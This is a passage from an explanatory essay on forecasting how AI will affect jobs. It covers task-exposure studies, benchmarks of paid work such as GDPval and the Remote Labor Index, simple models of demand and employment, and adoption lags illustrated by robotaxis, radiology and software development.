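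The AI Futures Project leaves such decisions out of its forecasts and assumes full speed, but it settled on this condition only in August. Some authors had already been forecasting this way, though their published notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns. Some of the change between the April and August medians could therefore come from the new condition.

To turn a full-speed forecast into an ordinary one, a forecaster also needs the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% at full speed and 10% with a serious slowdown, and the chance of such a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is

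0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

A forecaster could therefore say that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if development continues at full speed, but probably won't once the chance of intervention is included. The two chances are also linked, because fast progress gives companies and governments more reason to intervene. A forecaster who raises the 60% may have to raise the 30% as well.

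## From the tasks AI can do to the jobs it could automate

An AI that could replace the researchers at an AI company might still be unable to do most other jobs. Forecasting what happens to paralegals or nurses requires working out what they do all day and which parts of it AI can do.

Most researchers start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes occupations as lists of tasks. The version that Mertens and colleagues used for their study of text-based work contains 18,786 tasks. O*NET also includes ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is, and researchers can combine these ratings into weights.

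The weights can determine whether an occupation counts as automatable. Suppose AI can do three of the hypothetical warranty assessors' four tasks, but can't take calls from unhappy customers. That is 75% of the tasks by count, but only 55% by weight if the calls carry 45% of the weight. A researcher who calls an occupation automatable when AI can do at least 60% of it would include the assessors if counting tasks equally, but not if using the weights. Neither figure is a share of working time, because the ratings don't record hours, and an important daily task may take five minutes.

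### Occupations at risk and tasks exposed

The most famous study based on O*NET is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. With help from other machine learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne thought automating this work might become possible in "perhaps a decade or two".

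The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations rated high risk, meaning those with a probability of automation above 70%. Many readers took it as a forecast of job losses, but it isn't even an estimate of how many jobs machines could do. If ten equally large occupations each had a probability of 71%, all ten would count as high risk, although only about seven should turn out to be automatable. At 69%, none would count. Any mistake in the 70 labels could also carry over to the classifier's estimates for the other 632 occupations.

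Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033. They were writing about feasibility, so the fact that people still do these jobs doesn't refute them. Their view of what is hard to automate has held up less well. They treated originality and artistic skill as barriers, but logos, advertisements and sound effects were among the first freelance projects that AI completed to a professional standard. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) still call the study the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to computerization, but note that it predates generative AI.

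In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. By this standard, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

Exposure falls far short of automation. If a worker spends half the day on exposed tasks and AI halves the time they take, the worker saves a quarter of the day. Economists disagree about how much exposure will raise productivity. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel used the estimates from *GPTs are GPTs* to project that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Daron Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07 points, because he thinks most exposed tasks are of low value, can't yet be automated reliably,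 or both.

Exposure scores are also based on judgments of what a model could probably do. Since 2025, several groups have instead had models do the work and people grade the results.

### Two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test made up of tasks that professionals based on their own past work. The tasks cover the highest-earning, mainly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other experts compare unlabeled work by models and people on 220 of the tasks.

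*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on projects from freelancers on Upwork. A model gets the client's brief and input files, and evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The projects had a median price of $200, according to Scale Labs' rankings page for the test, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
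| Tasks | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 fields of freelance work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation | Trained evaluators, by majority vote of three |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

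Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval, which counts ties in the model's favor, so it was a little further from equaling an expert than many people would assume from the score. If two equally good experts tied in 10% of comparisons, each would match or beat the other 55% of the time. Experts also agreed with one another on only 71% of the gradings, so some verdicts probably came down to taste. The score is now more than a year old, and newer models would probably score well above it, because OpenAI's models had been improving on the test at a roughly steady rate.

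The scores were surprisingly far apart, given how similar the standards look. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-5 took both tests and passed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Task length doesn't explain it either, because models have done no worse on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones.

The kind of work probably matters more. Many of the freelance clients wanted 3D models, architectural plans, animation or edited audio, which people make with specialist software. Scale Labs reports that 46% of failed projects were amateurish in quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. Some had more than one fault. GDPval also includes media files, but its occupations come from high-wage knowledge work, which language models have had more training in. Nobody has run the same model on matched tasks under both sets of rules, so this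 explanation is partly a guess.

### Newer results and their price

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the summer of 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The top figure was 16.1% when the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the results in July. Even so, none of the three Fable 5 projects shown in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* would have satisfied a client.

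Part of the rise may have come from a better setup. The newer models could operate more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticized each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The budget per project had also increased, from $30 at launch to $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950 (150/0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Actual spending was lower because most attempts ended before reaching the limit. But a client would also have to review about six attempts, on average, to find one worth accepting.

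Checking AI's work can be hard. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

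To estimate how much time such scores could save an employer, suppose an expert spends an hour checking AI's attempt at a task and does the whole task herself if the attempt isn't good enough. With GDPval's average task length of seven hours and a 47.6% pass rate, she needs 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours on average, which saves a third of her time. For a freelance project of 11.5 hours and a 15.8% pass rate, she needs 10.7 hours and saves 7%. If checking took two hours, the freelance project would take her 11.7 hours, slightly longer than without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues analyzed a similar routine and also found potential savings in time and money.

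Both tests leave out much of what makes up a job. Models get all the files they need and clear instructions that don't change halfway through. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they did worse. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole digital profession.

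Their employer, Epoch AI, has tried to get closer to real jobs by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The models have to find the relevant context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria, which doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks. Epoch later tested six models, including two newer ones, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small research organization, but its results show that work can earn most of the marks and still lack much of what an employer needs.

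### Thousands of ordinary tasks

Mertens and colleagues, at MIT's FutureTech group, covered far more occupations with much smaller samples of work. They used GPT-4 to pick out the O*NET tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, leaving 11,768 tasks, or 62.6% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

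People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers, without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 on how a manager would see the work. A 7 meant the work was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations. Of the answers, 60% scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

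Longer tasks were only slightly harder. For the lowest of the three standards, Mertens and colleagues fitted

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T

where T is the time in minutes that a person needs. The table gives the success rates implied by this curve and by the ones for the higher standards.

| Human time | Usable without edits | At least average quality | Better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
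| 10 minutes | 68% | 58% | 33% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 45% | 24% |

With METR's much steeper slope for software tasks, a 60% success rate would fall to about 34% on tasks ten times as long. The freelance projects support the flatter curve, although they are a very different kind of work. Length may measure difficulty well only in programming.

The flat curve also means that AI is unlikely to go suddenly from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing them. Mertens and colleagues compare its progress to a rising tide, with success rates improving on short and long tasks together. But at any given time, AI is highly reliable only on short tasks. During the period they studied, even the best models reached 80% success only on tasks that take people about five minutes or less.

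For their 2030 projection, Mertens and colleagues assume that the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each year. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. That raised the odds from 1.5 to about 2.3, or by a factor of 1.4 a year. Five more years at that rate would bring the odds to almost 14, a success rate of 93%. Across tasks of different lengths, the projections range from 88% to 97% for work that is just good enough. For work that is better than an average person's, they range from 78% to 91%.

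They call this an upper bound because they expect limits on computing power and slower progress in hardware and algorithms. That holds only if they are right about the slowdown. None of their models is newer than August 2025, so the data can't reflect any acceleration in 2026. Progress at the pace METR found at Anthropic would reach these rates sooner.

The filter is a more serious limit for forecasting jobs. If language models can't do any of the tasks that GPT-4 screened out, their 60% success rate on the remaining 62.6% amounts to about 38% of all O*NET tasks, or 17% for better-than-average work. Both figures are probably too high, since many of the tasks that passed the filter are only partly text-based. For instance, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job group, at 69%, while legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. But the models only answered written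 questions about repairs and didn't carry them out, so these rates don't show that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

The graders also saw only the final answer, and each example came with all the necessary information. By contrast, an assistant in a real office may spend most of an afternoon finding out what the boss wants.

### When most of a job is automated

Suppose AI takes over 80% of a worker's time perfectly and instantly. The worker still has to do the other 20%, so output can rise by at most a factor of five. In general, if AI takes over a share s of the time,

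maximum output per worker = 1 / (1 − s)

times what it was before. How many workers an employer then needs depends on how much more customers buy. If they buy the same amount as before, one worker in five is enough. If they buy five times as much, everyone keeps their job.

Lower prices usually increase sales, and economists measure the effect as the price elasticity of demand, written ε. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles sales. Assume that labor is the only cost, AI is free, and competition passes all of the savings on to customers. The price then falls to 1 − s of its old level, and employment changes by a factor of

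(1 / (1 − s))^(ε − 1)

| Time automated | Maximum output per worker | Employment if sales don't grow (ε = 0) | Employment if ε = 0.5 | Employment if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50% | 71% | 141% |
| 80% | 5 times | 20% | 45% | 224% |
| 95% | 20 times | 5% | 22% | 447% |
| 100% | No limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, employment stays the same until AI automates the last task. The figures in the last column become less plausible further down, because for employment to reach 447% of its original level, customers would have to buy about 89 times as much. People might want that much more software, but they won't need that many more tax returns.

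AI's mistakes reduce both the gains in output and the losses of jobs. If AI can do 80% of a job and checking its work takes a tenth as long as doing it, the worker spends 8% of the original time on checks. If AI also fails 12% of the time, as in the low end of the MIT projection for 2030, redoing the failures takes another 9.6%. Adding the 20% that only a person can do brings the total to 37.6% of the original time, so output rises 2.7-fold instead of fivefold.

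The remaining tasks also change. Mertens and colleagues expect employers to rearrange many jobs around what people still do better. They cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that wages can rise or fall, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks required. An accountant who no longer types in receipts can spend more time on difficult questions that few others can answer. If AI instead answers those questions and leaves the typing to the accountant, many more people could do the job, and it would probably pay less.

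Some early evidence suggests that AI can also increase demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But these projects may have been more ambitious to begin with, and growth in one kind of project doesn't mean that freelancers overall have more work.

### How forecasters get from AI to employment

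Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for two separate judgments, one about AI's abilities in 2030 and one about the economy that would follow. They described three levels of progress:

| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do |
|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes |
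| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can |
| Rapid | Outperforming all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers; robots that can help in any home or factory |

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%.

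To measure the effect on work, Karger and colleagues used the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which is now 62%. Without assuming any of the three scenarios, the typical respondent in each group expected only a small decline, about what an aging population would cause anyway. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the rate to fall to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

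Even when economists imagined machines that could outperform every paralegal and clerk by 2030, they expected more than half of adults to be in the labor force twenty years later. That makes sense if demand grows, adoption takes decades, or people move into work that customers want humans to do. The economists may also have relied out of habit on history, which contains no example of such machines. Karger and colleagues mention a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. The participation rate would also understate job losses, since it counts people who are out of work but still looking.

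The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, Sacher and colleagues found that the company's staff and the public differed mainly over what AI would be able to do. Both results can be true, because Anthropic compared people who build AI with people who mostly don't, and asked about the next few years. Karger and colleagues were explaining why experts disagreed about the long run, when differences over how the economy responds have more time to grow.

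The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. If these were shares of working time, output per worker could rise fourfold for the staff and 1.4-fold for the US workers.

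Anthropic also ran each person's answers through its own economic model. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the public's figure is higher than the 3.5% that economists in the other survey expected in the rapid scenario, which involves superhuman machines. Anthropic's model probably predicts much more growth from time saved on tasks than economists would, so its growth figures depend a great deal on the model as well as on what people believe about AI. The higher figure therefore probably doesn't mean that the American public is more optimistic about growth than those economists.

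Workers also distinguish between AI doing their tasks and losing their jobs. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* reports on a separate Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their job in that time. They worried more about their junior colleagues. At Anthropic, 95% of staff expected the company to have more employees a year later, according to NDTV, although it was already hiring a much smaller share of junior technical staff as AI agents took on more of the work.

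## From a working demonstration to everyday use

Earlier technologies give some reason to expect that workers will keep their jobs for a while after AI can do most of the work. Engineers often need years to turn a working demonstration into a reliable system, and employers may need years more to change their work to use it.

### Small errors over many steps

A demonstration has to succeed only once, but an employer needs a system that succeeds nearly every time, often on jobs with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n.

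| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting a system's error rate per step to a tenth lets it do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. But a short demonstration barely shows the difference, because a system that is 99% reliable at each step already completes a ten-step task about nine times out of ten, which would impress most audiences.

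The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them, so it underestimates success in many jobs. If an AI agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its own mistakes, 99% reliability at each step effectively becomes 99.9%. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions will get many steps wrong in one job and few in others. Mertens and colleagues found that success rates fall only slowly as ordinary text-based tasks get longer, so errors in those tasks probably aren't independent.

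### Situations that tests leave out

Tests mostly contain common situations, because those are the ones testers can think of or collect. A traffic situation that comes up once in a million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 100,000-mile test. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, its cars would meet that situation about four times a week.

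Showing that a system rarely fails also takes a lot of testing. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this rule to cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026.

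### Checking the work

Until an employer can trust a system's output, someone has to check it, and learning when to stop checking takes a lot of work too. By the same 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one answer in a thousand is wrong takes about 3,000 checked answers without an error. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of an expert's time. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the employer may have to repeat the test after every update.

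People also get worse at checking as the system gets better. Someone who reads carefully when they find a mistake in every fifth document will probably start skimming after finding none in 500.

### Rebuilding the factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David compared computers with electric motors to explain why new technology can take so long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

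A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Making these changes usually meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had little reason to scrap it. Much of the delay in switching to electric motors therefore depended on how long old factories lasted, and a better motor wouldn't have shortened it by much.

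### Permission and blame

A reliable system may still need a license, and someone has to pay when it makes a mistake. A doctor or a taxi driver has insurance and can lose the right to work. If software misreads a scan, the hospital and the developer may blame each other, and insurers may refuse to cover the risk until courts have decided a few cases.

Regulators also have a reason to treat software differently from people, since every copy has the same faults. The authorities can suspend a taxi driver who ignores a road closure, but if a robotaxi ignores one, every other car running the same software might do the same. However, a single update can correct the whole fleet, while human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes.

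### Driverless cars since 1995

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98% of the way. The two researchers worked the accelerator and brakes, and steered for the other 52 miles. A taxi with this system would still have needed a driver, even if that driver steered for only 2% of the distance.

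DARPA, as ARPA was now called, then ran races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, and in 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo.

After such rapid progress, dates around 2020 seemed reasonable. In 2013 Nissan promised to sell self-driving cars by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services in 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. None of this happened on time. But in October 2020 Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. A prediction that driverless taxis would exist by 2020 would therefore have been right, although they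 were still far from common.

Growth since then has been fast, but from a tiny base. Claire Yubin Oh reported for Sherwood News that Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the figure at over 400,000 in February. The company now has 4,488 driverless vehicles, all of which it recalled in November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. They operate in 15 metropolitan areas and drive 50 million miles a quarter, about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

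Waymo may miss its target for this year. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), it said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In October it still reported only more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*. State data for California, its largest market, show a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September, only 8% above the previous peak in April. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also calculates that 47.9% of the miles driven there from July to September had no rider aboard. He suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, among other possible reasons.

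Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff, about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California. Hubbard found that this rate didn't fall between the second and third quarters, so the total amount of help is growing with the miles driven. One remote worker can presumably look after many cars, which still saves most of the labor of driving.

By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that an analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per mile.

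Even so, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 because its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem and made changes, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After the November order, it stopped freeway service in every market. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that only five of its 15 areas had offered freeway rides. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the latest construction-zone incidents. The regulator was evidently worried about what might happen the next time a car drove among road workers, a risk that can remain even when the average safety record is good.

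Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed stopped buses with flashing lights. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, federal investigators are now asking whether the software update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it. Rare situations can therefore cause delays even after engineers know about them.

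Robotaxis replace the driver and change little else. They use existing roads, and passengers don't have to learn a new way to travel. Reorganization therefore can't explain the 25 years between the cross-country trip and the first public service. Most of that time went into making the cars reliable and able to handle rare situations, and for long periods few people were working on the problem.

### Radiologists since 2016

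In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, radiologists are in greater demand than before. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology calls the shortage of radiologists a "crisis", and that some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month.

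The technology has spread too. The college lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumors, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. Chicago Booth Review's conclusion that Hinton was not wrong about the technology seems too generous, because he predicted software that would outperform radiologists, and a product can get clearance by doing one narrow job well.

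Combining many narrow tools doesn't necessarily replace a radiologist. Suppose a hospital runs 100 tools on every scan, each looking for a different problem and each raising a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, 63% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm, and someone will have to review their scans.

Radiologists also don't necessarily use a cleared tool just because it is available. In a survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents were using AI in 2024, compared with 20% in 2018. Radiologists who like AI may have been more willing to answer, and the 48% includes people who use it for only a small part of their work.

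Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also compare what they see with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, talk to other doctors and sign the report. Deena Mousa, in a 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. If AI did all of that instantly, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.64). An aging population and cheaper scans could absorb much of that increase. According to Mousa, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, so they don't seem to expect the work to disappear soon.

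Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast, because training one in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed it in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended around 2021, and today's shortage would be much more severe.

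### Software in 2026

Driving and medicine have strict regulators, and mistakes in either can kill people. Most software carries less risk, programmers are used to changing their tools, and AI is better at coding than at almost any other kind of work. So if AI's abilities can quickly be turned into finished products in any field, that should happen in software.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. The increase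 took ten months, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

Some of that increase would have happened without AI. AI fairly clearly raised output, but the size of the gain is uncertain. He et al. compared developers who had started using AI with their colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate could be due to chance. These methods probably underestimate a gain that grows over time.

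Developers became only about 12% more productive when they first used AI, but they improved over the following months. Output rose by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Old software may delay the gains from AI, as old factories delayed the gains from the electric motor, although the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which could also explain the difference.

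The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The company responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

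Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality held up. But that measure misses faults that take months to appear and code that nobody understands well enough to repair. Whether or not quality held up, the company changed a central part of its work in less than a year, far faster than factory owners replaced their buildings.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. AI raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by as much as 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (finished versions) by 30%.

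The contrast between 180% and 30% is a little unfair because the 180% includes autonomous agents, which complete an assigned task without supervision. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents, since they can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

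Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra output from AI is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights gives

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is what AI produces and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Increasing A tenfold raises it by 26%, and no further increase in A gets it much above that. More output then requires either more people or AI that can do the human part as well.

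Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves, where most of the benefit could be.

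### Companies using AI and people losing work

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks, but it changed the question in late 2025. Until then, it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from about 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then began asking about the use of AI in any business function, which also covers things like marketing and accounting. The share that said yes to this question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the two series are combined, adoption appears to nearly double around the end of 2025, mostly because the question changed.

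If the share of American businesses using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half in a little under five years. If the odds that a business uses AI keep growing by the same factor instead, the share will reach half in a little over three years. But a bakery that writes one advertisement with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated its call center, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

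The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In 2025 they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers, but they did not find losses across the whole workforce.

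It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the companies that used it should have cut back the most. The Danish result doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because companies that haven't adopted it could be hiring fewer people in the expectation of using it soon. Other research in the same review found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable, and that wages in sectors highly exposed to AI had not fallen, even though employment there had lagged since late 2022.

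The data fit a modest effect that falls mainly on people looking for their first job. That would make sense if employers find it easier to leave a junior position empty than to dismiss someone who knows how the company works. But the data also fit a slump in technology hiring caused by other things, such as higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic.

### Decades or a few years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. In their view, companies can't adopt AI faster than people learn new habits and institutions change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

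Others reply that AI is already spreading quickly, and Chicago Booth Review cites research that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call this comparison misleading because trying a chatbot costs almost nothing for someone who already owns a computer. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but AI use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

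A stronger objection is that companies might not have to reorganize to use future AI, just as they don't rebuild their offices to hire someone who works from home. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company like a new employee, uses the same software and messages its colleagues. He expects less capable systems to take so much effort to install that many companies will still be installing them when the remote worker arrives. Adoption could therefore be slow for years and then suddenly speed up.

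The objection is a good answer on reorganization, but robotaxis show its limits. A robotaxi is also a drop-in replacement for a worker, and robotaxis still took decades to become reliable enough for the public and to get permission to operate. An AI remote worker would be easier to deploy than a robotaxi, because a company can copy software in minutes without building thousands of cars, and most office mistakes don't injure anyone. Somebody would still need to check its work and take responsibility for it, at least at first.

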